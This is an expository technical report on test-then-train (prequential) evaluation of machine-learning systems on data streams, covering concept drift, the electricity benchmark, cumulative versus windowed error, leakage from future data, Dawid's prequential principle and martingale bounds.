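# Test-then-train (prequential) evaluation on data streams, and what the sliding-window error measures

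## Data streams, concept drift and why ordinary test sets fail

Test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation, measures the error of a machine-learning system that keeps learning while it works. The system predicts each new example, the evaluator scores the prediction, and then the system trains on the example. Researchers often average the scores over only the most recent predictions, which gives the sliding-window error. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, describe test-then-train as the most common evaluation strategy in practice for data streams. It is common because ordinary test sets suit streams badly.

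### A stream and the learner that follows it

A data stream is a sequence of examples that arrive in order, without a fixed end, from a source that may change. Each example is a pair (X, y), where X is the input, a list of measurements, and y is the label to predict. Electricity prices are an everyday example, and researchers in this field have worked on one such stream for two decades. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) reviewed more than 150 papers in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* and judged this electricity dataset to be probably the most used of all.

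The data come from the electricity market of New South Wales, Australia, and contain 45,312 half-hourly records from 7 May 1996 to 5 December 1998. The inputs are the date and time, the price and demand in New South Wales and neighbouring Victoria, and the scheduled transfer of power between the two states (Bifet, Gama and Harries, 2014, catalogue entry *electricity*). The label is UP or DOWN, depending on how the price moves relative to its average over the last 24 hours. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) reports that DOWN is the correct label 58% of the time.

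A learner is the procedure that does the updating, and a model is the fixed predictor that the learner holds at one moment. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, write the model at time t as a function Lₜ from inputs to labels, and the learner's work as the step from one model to the next:

Lₜ₊₁ = train((Xₜ, yₜ), Lₜ)

Naive Bayes is a simple learner of this kind. It keeps a table that counts how often each input value has occurred with each label, and it predicts the label that the counts make most probable. When a half-hour record arrives with its label, the learner adds one to the matching counts, so the model at half past twelve differs from the model at noon. The table stays small, which matters because a stream may never end and can't be stored in full.

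A loss is the penalty for one prediction. For labels such as UP and DOWN, it is usually the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the share of wrong answers. For a numerical forecast, such as the price itself, a common choice is the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

Some errors are unavoidable. Suppose that on cold weekday evenings the price goes UP seven times in ten, and nothing in the inputs distinguishes the evenings when it does from those when it doesn't. The best possible predictor always predicts UP on these evenings and is wrong 30% of the time. In general, the best predictor picks the most probable label for each input X and is wrong with probability 1 − max p(y | X), where p(y | X) is the probability of label y given X. The average of this error probability over all inputs is the Bayes error, the lowest error any predictor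 could reach.

The Bayes error varies widely between problems. *On evaluating stream learning algorithms* (Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues, 2012) gives it as 14% for Waveform and 26% for LED, two artificial benchmarks with three and ten classes respectively. A learner with an error of 27% is therefore close to perfect on LED but makes nearly twice as many errors as necessary on Waveform. For a real stream such as the electricity prices, the Bayes error is unknown because the true probabilities are unknown, so an error of 20% might leave much room for improvement or hardly any.

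### What can change

Half-hourly records always differ somewhat, so "change" has to mean more than a difference between records. MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a chapter in the textbook that accompanies the MOA software for stream experiments, treats each example as the output of a random process that has some probability distribution at that moment. Change occurs when the distribution varies. A single unusual record is an outlier, and a learner would be wrong to rebuild its model in response.

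Formally, drift has occurred between time 0 and time 1 if p₀(X, y) ≠ p₁(X, y) for some X, where p(X, y) is the joint distribution of inputs and labels. This distribution factors in two ways:

p(X, y) = p(X) · p(y | X) = p(y) · p(X | y)

Each factor corresponds to something that can change. Gama and colleagues illustrate the factors in their survey with a reader who wants a filter to pick out relevant articles from property news. The reader is looking for a flat to live in, so articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not.

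- **The inputs change.** The news site gets a new editor, and the writing style changes. Dwelling houses are still what the reader wants. Here p(X) has moved and p(y | X) has not. Common names for this are covariate shift and virtual drift.
- **The class proportions change.** A crisis brings more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes. Each sort of article reads as it did before, but p(y) has moved. This is prior probability shift.
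- **The relation of inputs to labels changes.** The reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday. The same articles keep coming, and their labels swap. Now p(y | X) has moved, and this is real concept drift.

Terminology in the field is inconsistent. In this report, a concept is the relation between inputs and labels at a given time, and concept drift has the broad sense of any change in the data distribution.

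Souza and colleagues point out that a shift in class proportions can also change p(y | X) where the classes overlap, even if the articles within each class stay the same. As an invented example, suppose a filter should pass articles on dwelling houses and reject those on holiday homes, and the word "terrace" occurs in 10% of the former and 30% of the latter. When the two classes are equally common, an article containing the word is about a dwelling house with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%, so the filter should reject it. Once dwelling houses make up 90% of the articles, the probability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.03), or 75%, so the filter should pass the same article.

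If the relation between inputs and labels changes but the inputs do not, monitoring the inputs cannot reveal the change. After a reader buys a home, for example, property articles look the same as before, and only the reader's new judgements of them show that something has changed. An evaluation therefore needs fresh labels to detect this kind of drift.

Real streams mix these changes. Žliobaitė attributes the drift in the electricity data to changing consumption habits, unexpected events and the seasons. One event came on 2 May, partway through the record, when wholesale electricity trading opened between New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. According to *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022), a comparison of drift-detection algorithms, three inputs that had been constant began to fluctuate that day. The inputs clearly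 changed, but it is harder to tell whether their link to price movements changed on the same day.

Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time, and Gama and colleagues distinguish four patterns. Abrupt drift is a sudden switch, as when engineers at a chemical plant replace a sensor with one that has a different calibration. Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, as when the old sensor slowly wears out and reads further off each week. In gradual drift, two distinct concepts alternate with no intermediate states, and the new one appears more and more often, as when a reader's interest moves from dwelling houses to holiday homes but keeps returning to dwelling houses for a while. Recurring drift brings back an old concept, as when summer demand for electricity returns each year. The pattern matters for evaluation because a learner that copes well with a worn sensor may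 adapt slowly after the sensor is replaced.

### Why shuffled and fixed test sets mislead

With an ordinary, finite dataset, the evaluator shuffles the examples, trains a model on one part and measures its error on the rest. If data are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The evaluator splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, repeats this until every part has served as the test set, and averages the ten errors. Both methods assume that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, but neither assumption holds for data streams.

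Shuffling destroys the order of the records, which can raise or lower the measured error. In the electricity data, it would put records from 1998 into the training set and records from 1996 into the test set, so the model would use later data to predict earlier records. It would also let a model train on the records for 10:00 and 11:00 before being tested on 10:30. Because neighbouring records tend to be similar, the measured error would then be too low.

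The opposite mistake, an error estimate that is too high, happens when shuffling pools two concepts. Suppose the property reader buys the house halfway through the data. In each half the type of home determines the label, so the Bayes error is zero. If the halves are shuffled together, articles on dwelling houses are relevant half the time, as are articles on holiday homes, and a model without the date as an input can do no better than chance. Cross-validation would give an error of about 50% on a stream where a learner that adapted to the change would be wrong only for a short while after the purchase. Souza and colleagues call this temporal overlap. Where the concepts are known, they suggest a rough test for it, which is to train one model per concept and another on all the data, and see whether the separate models do better on average.

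A single score is also inadequate because the model changes as the learner sees more examples. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues show that the accuracy of a decision-tree learner on a web-mining problem climbs steeply at first and stays near 80% beyond ten million examples. A test early in that run would have measured a model that the learner soon replaced. An evaluation therefore needs a curve over time even on a stream without drift. Drift increases this need, because a learner that does well on the first half of a stream and badly on the second can have the same average as one that is mediocre throughout.

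A test set fixed in advance can be taken from a single period, which leaves the sequence intact, but it goes out of date. Suppose the property reader labelled the test articles before buying the house. A learner that has followed the change perfectly will now get every article wrong, while one that has ignored the change will get them all right. Real drift is seldom so complete, but an old test set is still biased against learners that adapt.

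Evaluation practice has varied a good deal as a result. Haug and colleagues collected the results that five papers reported for one standard algorithm, the Hoeffding tree. The accuracies ranged from 66.83% to 80.34% on Covertype, a dataset of forest types, and from 75.35% to 79.20% on the electricity data. Haug and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in evaluation strategy and to unspecified behaviour, but the published numbers are not enough to separate the two causes. The 13.5-point spread on Covertype is larger than most of the improvements that papers in this field report.

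### Periodic holdout evaluation and its price

The most direct repair is to keep the separate test set and renew it. In periodic holdout evaluation the learner trains on the stream as usual, and at regular intervals the evaluator applies the current model to a set of examples that the learner never trains on. MOA implements this with two settings, the size j of the test set and the number k of examples between tests. With M test examples the holdout error is the plain average

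(1/M) · Σ L(y, ŷ)

where ŷ is the model's prediction and L is now the loss. Plotted at each test, it gives a curve over time. If the test examples come from the concept now in force, the estimate is unbiased: it is too high as often as it is too low, with no lean either way. No other method measures the current model so directly, which is why researchers use it as the standard against which to check cheaper estimates.

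Testing on a holdout set from the current concept requires enough fresh labelled examples at every test. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues calculate that, in the worst case, estimating an error rate with 95% confidence takes about 1,000 independent predictions for a margin of 3 percentage points and 10,000 for a margin of 1 point. The electricity market produces 48 records a day, so a test set of 1,000 records would take three weeks to fill, and one of 10,000 about seven months. None of those records could be used for training, and the larger set would itself span several seasons of drift.

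Artificial streams avoid this problem because a program can generate as many extra examples from the current distribution as the experimenter wants. A real market has only one price for 10:30 on a given morning, so the experimenter can't draw another. It is also not always possible to know which recent examples belong to the current concept, as Gama and colleagues concede. According to *Classification*, another chapter of the MOA textbook, the evaluation may also overestimate performance if the test examples come from a stable period of the stream.

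Testing less often requires fewer labels, but a concept that appears and disappears between two tests does not show up on the curve. A result at one moment also may not hold before or after it. Haug and colleagues conclude that holdout evaluation should generally be kept for cases where both the data distribution and the model are known to be stable.

Someone who runs a learner on a live stream wants to know how well it predicts now and how quickly it recovers after a change. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, similarly describe the aim of research on abrupt, gradual and incremental drift as keeping the drop in accuracy small and the recovery fast. Recovery is harder to measure than current performance because it requires knowing when the drift began. *AIBL* (2026) tests its learner, which predicts from stored examples, on the last 35,312 electricity records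 in their original order, but gives no recovery times because the data don't show when drift occurred. Measuring current performance still requires fresh labelled examples. Test-then-train evaluation takes them from the stream itself, scoring the model on each record just before the learner trains on it.

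## The test-then-train loop and the cumulative error

The test-then-train loop is short. Here L is the loss, and the arrow means "becomes":

```
model ← untrained
for i = 1, 2, 3, ...
    receive the input x_i
    p_i ← model(x_i)                    (predict)
    receive the true label y_i
    e_i ← L(y_i, p_i)                   (score)
    model ← train((x_i, y_i), model)    (update)
```

The developers of CapyMOA, a Python toolkit for stream experiments, point out that the last two steps, scoring and training, can happen in either order. The prediction has already been made, so training cannot change its score. Prediction must come before training, because otherwise the model would already have seen the answer. The loop also assumes that each label arrives before the next input. This assumption often fails in practice, and a later section discusses it.

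### Ten examples by hand

In an invented version of the electricity stream, the only input is whether demand is high or low. The price goes UP with probability 80% when demand is high and DOWN with probability 80% when demand is low, so the Bayes error is 20%. The learner counts how often each label has occurred at each level of demand and predicts the more frequent label for the current level, or DOWN if the counts are equal.

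| i | Demand | Counts before (UP, DOWN) | Prediction | Label | Loss | Average loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 0, 0 | DOWN | UP | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | high | 1, 0 | UP | DOWN | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | low | 0, 0 | DOWN | DOWN | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | high | 1, 1 | DOWN | UP | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | high | 2, 1 | UP | UP | 0 | 0.60 |
| 6 | low | 0, 1 | DOWN | DOWN | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 | high | 3, 1 | UP | UP | 0 | 0.43 |
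| 8 | low | 0, 2 | DOWN | UP | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | low | 1, 2 | DOWN | DOWN | 0 | 0.44 |
| 10 | high | 4, 1 | UP | UP | 0 | 0.40 |

Ten labels gave ten tests and ten updates.

The learner made a mistake at example 1 because it had no data, and at example 4 because the counts were tied after the price had gone DOWN, the less likely outcome, at example 2. From example 5 onwards the model predicts UP for high demand and DOWN for low demand, which is the best possible rule, so its mistake at example 8 was unavoidable bad luck. The average loss after ten examples is 40%, but the current model's true error is 20%.

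### Testing and training in chunks

Some learners are too slow to update on every example, so evaluators run the same loop on chunks. The model predicts every example in a chunk, the evaluator scores the predictions, and the learner then trains on the whole chunk. Another Python package, stream-learn, calls this chunk version TestThenTrain in its *Stream Evaluators* documentation, so a paper that uses the name may mean either procedure.

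With chunks of five, the learner makes different mistakes on the ten-example stream. The untrained model predicts DOWN for all of the first five examples and is wrong on 1, 4 and 5. The learner then trains on those five, and the new model gets only example 8 wrong in the second chunk. The total happens to be four again, but example 5 is now a mistake because the model that predicted it had not yet trained on the first four.

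Testing in chunks therefore uses an older model than necessary. In a chunk of 1,000 electricity records, the last prediction comes from a model that is three weeks out of date. If the concept changes early in the chunk, a learner that could have recovered within 50 records cannot start adapting until the chunk ends. But because the model stays fixed within a chunk, the chunk's average loss is the result of a small holdout test of a single model.

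In *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data*, Celik and Vanschoren (2020) studied systems that search automatically for a good combination of algorithms and settings. They chose chunks because chunks do not penalize early mistakes and allow more consistent measurements of training time. Whether early mistakes are penalized depends on how the evaluator treats the first chunk. Their systems run on an initial batch before they predict anything. If the evaluator does the same in the ten-example stream and scores only the second chunk, the error is 20% instead of 40%.

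scikit-multiflow's *EvaluatePrequential*, an older Python implementation, has separate options for the two choices: how many examples to pass to the model at a time, and how many to train on before scoring begins. A published score is hard to compare with another unless the authors report both.

### How the order breaks without notice

The prediction for example i may depend only on the input xᵢ and the i − 1 examples before it. Code that breaks this rule runs without an error message, and the score usually looks better.

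The simplest violation is to train on each example before testing on it. In the ten-example stream, the count for high demand would already be 1 to 0 for UP when the model predicted example 1, so the prediction would be right. Only example 8 would still be wrong, and the error would fall from 40% to 10%, half the Bayes error. A learner that memorised every example could reach zero error on labels chosen by coin toss if no two inputs were the same.

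Scaling can also leak information about future data, though less obviously. Many learners work best when each input has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so researchers subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose demand averages 100 units in the first half of a stream and 200 in the second, with a standard deviation of 10 in each half. A scaler that uses only past data turns the first value of 200 into +10, far outside the range the model has trained on. A scaler that uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole file, which are 150 and about 51, turns it into roughly +1. The jump in the learner's input is then much smaller than the one whose effect the evaluation should measure.

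The remedy is to make the scaler part of the learner. In *Retrieval-Augmented Online Learning for Concept Drift Adaptation*, Du (2025) standardised the inputs of three streams with running means and variances computed only from past data. With the *River* toolkit (Montiel, Halford and colleagues, 2021), a user can chain a scaler to a model so that each example passes through both in turn.

A feature can also contain the label. If the task is to forecast the 10:30 price, an average of prices over the 24 hours up to and including 10:30 is computed partly from that price. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, corrected an error of this kind in their earlier work. Their method uses a window of recent values to set the width of an interval around a forecast. The window originally included the value to be predicted, which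 invalidated their proof of how often the interval would contain the true value. The corrected window ends one step earlier.

Finally, choosing settings can break the test-then-train order even when the loop is unchanged. If someone runs 50 versions of a learner over a whole stream and publishes the best score, later labels have helped choose the settings for earlier predictions. Opoku and Banahene avoided this by choosing settings on the first 25% of each real stream and measuring performance on the rest.

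### A test for leaks from the future

Opoku and Banahene also built a test for their code. They compute the forecast and the interval at a chosen time t on the original stream. They then replace every value from t onwards, including the one to be predicted, with unrelated values and recompute the features, forecasts and intervals. The code passes only if the forecast, the features and both ends of the interval at time t are identical to the last bit. Any difference means that the calculation depended on the value being predicted or on later values.

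They ran 630 such checks on ten methods, three types of stream and several forecasters, and none failed. Some of the checks were at times when a forecaster refits its model. As a control, they also included a forecaster that returns the true value, and the test detected it. Without this control, the zero failures could have come from a test that detects nothing.

The same idea applies to streams of inputs and labels, with one adjustment. The model has the input xₜ when it predicts, so the tester must keep xₜ and replace only the label yₜ and everything after it.

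Whether the tester detects the leak also depends on which outputs the tester compares. With the learner that trains before it predicts, the counts after example 7 in the table are 4 and 1 if the label is UP, and 3 and 2 if the tester changes it to DOWN. The prediction is UP in both cases, so the tester would miss the leak by comparing predicted labels but would find it by comparing the counts or probabilities derived from them.

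The test covers only the steps that the tester repeats. If a file was scaled before the test began, or if someone chose the settings by looking at the whole stream, the two runs would agree despite the leak.

### The cumulative error

The last column of the table is the cumulative prequential error, the average loss over all predictions since the start of the stream:

P(i) = (1/i) · Σ eₖ, with the sum over k = 1, ..., i

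The evaluator does not need to store the losses. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues give an update that needs only the previous average and the number of examples:

P(i) = (eᵢ + (i − 1) · P(i − 1)) / i

At example 8, for instance, the previous average is 3/7 and the new loss is 1, so P(8) = (1 + 7 · 3/7) / 8 = 0.5. Memory use stays constant regardless of stream length. If some labels never arrive, the evaluator can average over only the labelled examples.

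The cumulative error P(i) gives each of the first i losses the same weight, 1/i. A mistake on example 1 therefore counts as much at the end of the stream as the latest prediction, although the model that made it no longer exists. This is why the cumulative error is pessimistic on a stationary stream, one whose distribution never changes. Let pₖ be the probability that the model tested on example k is wrong. The expected value of P(i) is the average of p₁ to pᵢ, whereas a holdout test at that moment measures only the current model. As long as the learner is improving, this average is higher than the current model's error.

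How long the gap lasts depends on how the learner improves. In the ten-example stream, the learner makes three mistakes in its first four predictions and then holds the best rule. If it kept that rule, the early mistakes would soon have little effect because the learning stopped early. The expected cumulative error after i examples would be 0.2 + 2.2/i, which is 22.2% after 100 examples and 20.2% after 1,000.

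Most learners improve more slowly. Suppose the gap between the model's error and the Bayes error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of training examples, a common rate in learning theory. The average of 1/√k over the first i examples is about 2/√i, so the cumulative error is about twice as far above the Bayes error as the current model's error is. A longer stream shrinks both gaps but leaves their ratio about the same.

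### The comparison with holdout and the convergence theorem

Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues compared the estimates on artificial streams without drift, which can generate as many holdout examples as needed. They used the Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that splits a branch once there are enough examples to determine the best split. Two of their streams were LED and Waveform, whose Bayes errors are 26% and 14%. In LED, the learner must identify the digit on a seven-segment display when each segment has a 10% chance of being inverted. In Waveform, it must identify the type of a curve from 21 noisy measurements. The other two, Random Tree and RandomRBF, are two-class problems with ten inputs. The published curves are averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

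On Waveform, the cumulative error was somewhat higher than the holdout error, as expected from the argument about past models. On all four streams, averages that discount old losses, including the sliding-window error, converged quickly to the holdout curve. All the estimates used the same learner and data, so the difference comes from the averaging.

They also proved that the cumulative error eventually reaches the right value. If B is the Bayes error, then P(i) tends to B as i grows, under these assumptions:

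- The examples are independent of each other.
- The distribution that generates them is stationary.
- The learner is consistent: given enough examples, its error is as close to B as desired, with a probability as high as desired.

The proof splits the stream at some example N, chosen so late that the learner's error is already close to B:

P(i) − B = (1/i) · Σ(k ≤ N) (eₖ − B) + (1/i) · Σ(k > N) (eₖ − B)

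The first sum, which contains the early mistakes, has a fixed number of terms, none larger than 1, so after division by i it shrinks to zero as i grows. The terms in the second sum come from models whose error probability is near B, and by the law of large numbers their average also approaches zero.

The assumption about the learner is demanding, because a learner that cannot represent the best rule will settle at some error above B, however many examples it sees. By the same splitting argument, its cumulative error tends to that higher value. A flat curve is therefore evidence that the learner has stopped improving, not that it has reached the Bayes error. Real streams such as the electricity prices also violate the other two assumptions.

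Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues also give a figure for finite streams, using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. With 18,444 examples, the cumulative error is within 1 percentage point of the average error of all the models so far, with 95% probability. This does not bound the distance to the current model's error, which may be larger if the learner is still improving.

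### The loop in current software

The main toolkits all implement the loop, under different names. MOA's *The Graphical User Interface*, another chapter of the MOA textbook, lists a task called EvaluateInterleavedTestThenTrain, which weights all examples equally and so yields the cumulative error. EvaluatePrequential can add a sliding window or a fading factor. The two tasks are equivalent if the window is as long as the whole dataset. In River, which replaced scikit-multiflow and Creme, the function is progressive_val_score. Montiel and colleagues illustrate it with a Hoeffding tree that reaches 77.58% accuracy on 1,000 Waveform examples. Its cumulative error is thus 22.4%, about 8 points above the Bayes error. We can't tell from that number alone how much of the gap is due to the final model and how much to the weaker models before it.

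CapyMOA returns both the cumulative and the windowed scores from one pass. In its cumulative evaluator, `window_size` controls only how often it calculates the score, which still includes every loss since the start.

The tutorial run on the electricity data shows why both scores are useful. A Hoeffding tree has a cumulative error of 18.3% over the whole stream. Over successive blocks of 4,500 records, its error ranges from 12.2% in the first block to 25.4% in the ninth. At the end of the ninth block, the cumulative error was 18.7%, nearly 7 points lower than the error on that block. The cumulative error is reliably pessimistic only when the data are stationary and the learner is improving. On this stream the learner did best near the start, and its low early error kept the cumulative error down when its later error rose.

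The loop also works for models that never change their weights. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables. It predicts a new row's label from that row's input and a set of labelled rows given as context. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran such models on seven streams in *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning*. After the model predicts a row's label, the true label arrives and the row becomes available for the context. The "update" step here means changing the context, which holds at most 1,000 rows.

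Since the context soon fills up, the learner needs a rule for what to keep. Lee and colleagues' method gives three quarters of the space to the most recent rows and the rest to older rows whose labels the model had been unsure about. When the older rows exceed their share, the method removes one that closely resembles another with the same label. It records the model's uncertainty at prediction time, before the label is known, which is consistent with the test-then-train order.

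With a model called TabICL-v2, this method had the highest cumulative accuracy on all seven streams. It beat the best of six conventional stream learners by 0.45 to 19.59 percentage points. The largest lead was on RIALTO, where it reached 92.04% against 72.45%. Training in advance gives the network an advantage over learners that begin with no data, and the cumulative score includes that advantage. It could also cause another kind of leak. If the tables used in advance included the test stream, the network would have been trained on the answers before its first prediction. Replacing later values would not reveal this leak, because the weights would be the same in both runs.

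## Dawid's prequential principle and what the error estimates

The word "prequential" is older than research on data streams. Dawid set out a prequential approach to statistical theory in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). The word joins "predictive" and "sequential", according to the abstract of his later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*. Dawid proposed to judge a statistical method by turning it into a system that forecasts each observation from the ones before it, then comparing these one-step-ahead forecasts with what happened.

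As in the test-then-train loop, the forecaster makes each forecast before seeing the outcome. Dawid calls this rule "no peeping" in his lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*. His approach covers more than learners. The forecaster may be a formula or a person, and a forecast may be a number, an action or a probability distribution. For example, it covers a weather forecaster who announces a chance of rain every morning, even with no explicit model behind the number.

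Dawid contrasts the approach with cross-validation, which also never uses an observation to predict itself. In cross-validation, the noon record can help predict the midnight record and vice versa, so each error depends on both records. In a prequential assessment, only the earlier record helps predict the later one.

### The weak principle

Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, state two principles. Under the weak prequential principle, a judgement of the forecasts should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that occurred, not on what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently.

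*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) includes a small example from the 2019 baseball World Series. Before each of the seven games, several forecasters gave a probability that the Washington Nationals would win. One always gave 50%, and another was an imaginary fan of the team.

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
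| Fan's forecast | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Did the Nationals win? | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Under the weak principle, the table holds everything a judge needs. How the fan arrived at 80% for the third game doesn't matter.

Some familiar statistical criteria, including the significance level, violate the principle. Dawid and Vovk describe two forecasters who predict a series of measurements using normal distributions with variance 1. They make the same forecast for the first value. After that, one expects each value to lie near half the previous one, and the other expects each value to lie near 2, whatever came before. If every measurement turns out to be 4, their forecasts are identical throughout, because half of 4 is 2.

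A judge might nevertheless test them on the last value, by asking how probable a result of 4 or more was under each forecaster's complete model. For the second forecaster, 4 is two standard deviations above the expected 2, which gives a probability of 0.023. Before any data arrive, the first forecaster's model gives the last value a mean of 0 and a variance of 4/3, so the probability is 0.00027. This is about 85 times smaller, although the two forecasters issued the same forecasts on the observed data. The difference comes entirely from forecasts that the first would have issued after other values.

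Holdout evaluation also violates the weak principle, because two learners that make the same predictions on every example in the stream can disagree on the holdout examples and so receive different scores. This isn't a defect, since a holdout test is meant to try the current model on new inputs.

### The strong principle

A judge also wants to know whether chance could explain a bad score. The usual test compares the score with the range expected if the forecasts were right. Calculating that range seems to require the forecaster's complete model, which the judge may not have. Under the strong prequential principle, the comparison must not depend on the complete model, at least for long sequences.

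Dawid's test of calibration meets the requirement. A forecaster is calibrated if events with a forecast probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Let pᵢ be the forecast probability of an event and let xᵢ be 1 if it happened and 0 if not. The test statistic is

Z = Σ(xᵢ − pᵢ) / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

If the events occur with the forecast probabilities, Z follows a standard normal distribution in the long run, for almost any model behind the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 400 days and it rains on 150 of them. The forecasts imply 120 rainy days, so Z = 30/√84, or about 3.3. If the forecast probabilities were correct, Z would be that far from zero only about one time in a thousand. The judge can conclude that the forecasts were too low without knowing how the forecaster produced them.

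Calibration on average is a weak requirement. If it rained every second day, a constant forecast of 50% would meet it while missing the pattern. Dawid and Vovk therefore also require calibration on subsets of days that a rule picks in advance from past information, such as all days that follow a dry one. It always rains on those days, so the constant forecast fails.

### What stream researchers kept and what they changed

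The sliding-window error satisfies the weak prequential principle because the evaluator computes it only from predictions and labels. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues cite Dawid's 1984 paper as the source of the method. Their use of the 0-1 loss also fits his approach, since in his slides he measures a forecaster by the sum of its losses and leaves the choice of loss open. Dawid and Vovk add that a probability forecast implies a decision, which is the action with the lowest expected loss. Under the 0-1 loss, that action is predicting the most probable label, so a stream learner's error rate is the average loss of its implied decisions.

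Stream researchers, however, usually score only the decision and not the probabilities behind it. In the World Series example, the constant forecast and the fan both predict a Nationals win in every game, if 50% counts as a prediction of a win, so each is wrong in three games of seven. The average squared difference between forecast and outcome is 0.250 for the constant forecast and 0.274 for the fan, whose 80% forecast for the third game was far from the outcome. Choe and Ramdas call a score strictly proper if only the true probability gives the best expected result. The squared difference gives a strictly proper score, but the 0-1 loss does not, because any forecast on the right side of 50% does equally well. If a learner's probabilities became far too confident after a drift, its error rate would not change as long as its most probable label stayed the same.

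Stream researchers still refer to the older aim when they introduce the method. The abstract of *Experimenting with prequential variations for data stream learning evaluation* (2019) repeats the premise that the purpose of statistical inference is to make sequential probability forecasts. It then compares three variants (basic window, sliding window and fading factors) that concern which past results count, not the probabilities.

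The other change is forgetting older losses. Dawid's overall measure sums the loss over the whole sequence, which corresponds to the cumulative error. His principle does not require a window, but it allows one because the average of the last w losses also depends only on forecasts and outcomes.

### Log loss as a code length

If the learner predicts probabilities and is scored by log loss, its cumulative loss is also the length in bits of a message that transmits all the labels. The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred, so it is 1 for a probability of 1/2 and 2 for 1/4. An ideal code uses exactly that many bits for an outcome of probability p. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* sets out this identity. For the seven World Series results, the message takes 7 bits with the constant forecast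 and 7.66 with the fan's forecasts.

A sender can transmit labels without transmitting the model if the receiver has the same inputs and runs the same learner. The sender encodes the first label with the untrained model's probabilities. The receiver decodes it with the same model, and both then train on it, so they have identical models for the second label. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes this procedure and credits the principle to Dawid. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), a neural network trained this way encoded the labels of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in 4.10 kilobits, or 2.1% of their uncompressed length.

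In the ten-example electricity stream, the learner made four mistakes. Its final model, applied to all ten examples, would have made only two, on examples 2 and 8. The two extra mistakes came from having to learn the rule. With log loss, this excess is extra code length in bits, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) interprets it as approximately the number of bits needed to describe the final model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) proves a related theorem, in which the excess is at least a description length of the trained parameters plus a correction term. A sliding window discards this part of the score. The log loss over the last w predictions is the number of bits needed to send only the last w labels to a receiver who already has the earlier ones.

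### A bound that survives drift

Real streams rarely satisfy the assumptions of the convergence theorem for the cumulative error, so this section considers what the average loss estimates without them.

Let eᵢ be the loss on example i, a number between 0 and 1. Let rᵢ, the conditional risk, be the expected value of eᵢ given everything that happened before the example arrived. The model that will make the prediction already exists at that point, so rᵢ is that model's error probability on the data as they are at that moment.

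The difference dᵢ = eᵢ − rᵢ is the part of the loss due to luck, and its expected value given the past is zero. Such a difference is called a martingale difference, and the running sum of these differences is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Even if the game changes from round to round and the gambler changes tactics in response to earlier rounds, the winnings have no tendency to rise or fall, provided that each round is fair given what came before.

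From here it takes three steps to bound the luck in an average over n predictions.

1. Given the past, dᵢ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, then gives E[exp(λdᵢ) | past] ≤ exp(λ²/8) for every number λ.
2. This holds whatever the past was, so the bounds for successive steps multiply: E[exp(λ(d₁ + ... + dₙ))] ≤ exp(nλ²/8).
3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the average of the dᵢ reaches ε is at most exp(nλ²/8 − nλε). The best choice, λ = 4ε, turns this into exp(−2nε²).

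The same argument covers averages that are too low, so the chance of a deviation of ε in either direction is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). If we set this equal to δ and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ

|(1/n) Σeᵢ − (1/n) Σrᵢ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999) prove the exp(−2nε²) bound for each direction in *Beating the Hold-Out* by conditioning on the past in this way. Choe and Ramdas apply the same martingale argument to the difference between two forecasters' scores, without assuming stationarity.

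In the ten-example stream, we can compute both the average conditional risk and the observed error. If high and low demand are equally common, the models that predicted examples 1, 3 and 4 have a conditional risk of 50%, because they output DOWN at both levels of demand. The other seven have a conditional risk of 20%. The average is 29%, while the observed error is 40%. With n = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound allows a gap of 43 points, so it is useless on so short a stream. For the 45,312 electricity records, it allows a gap of only 0.64 points. The Hoeffding tree's cumulative error of 18.3% is therefore a close estimate of the average risk of the models that made the predictions, even though neighbouring records are similar and the market changed.

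The same formula gives the 18,444 examples that Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues calculated for a margin of 1 point, and the martingale version shows that this figure does not require independence.

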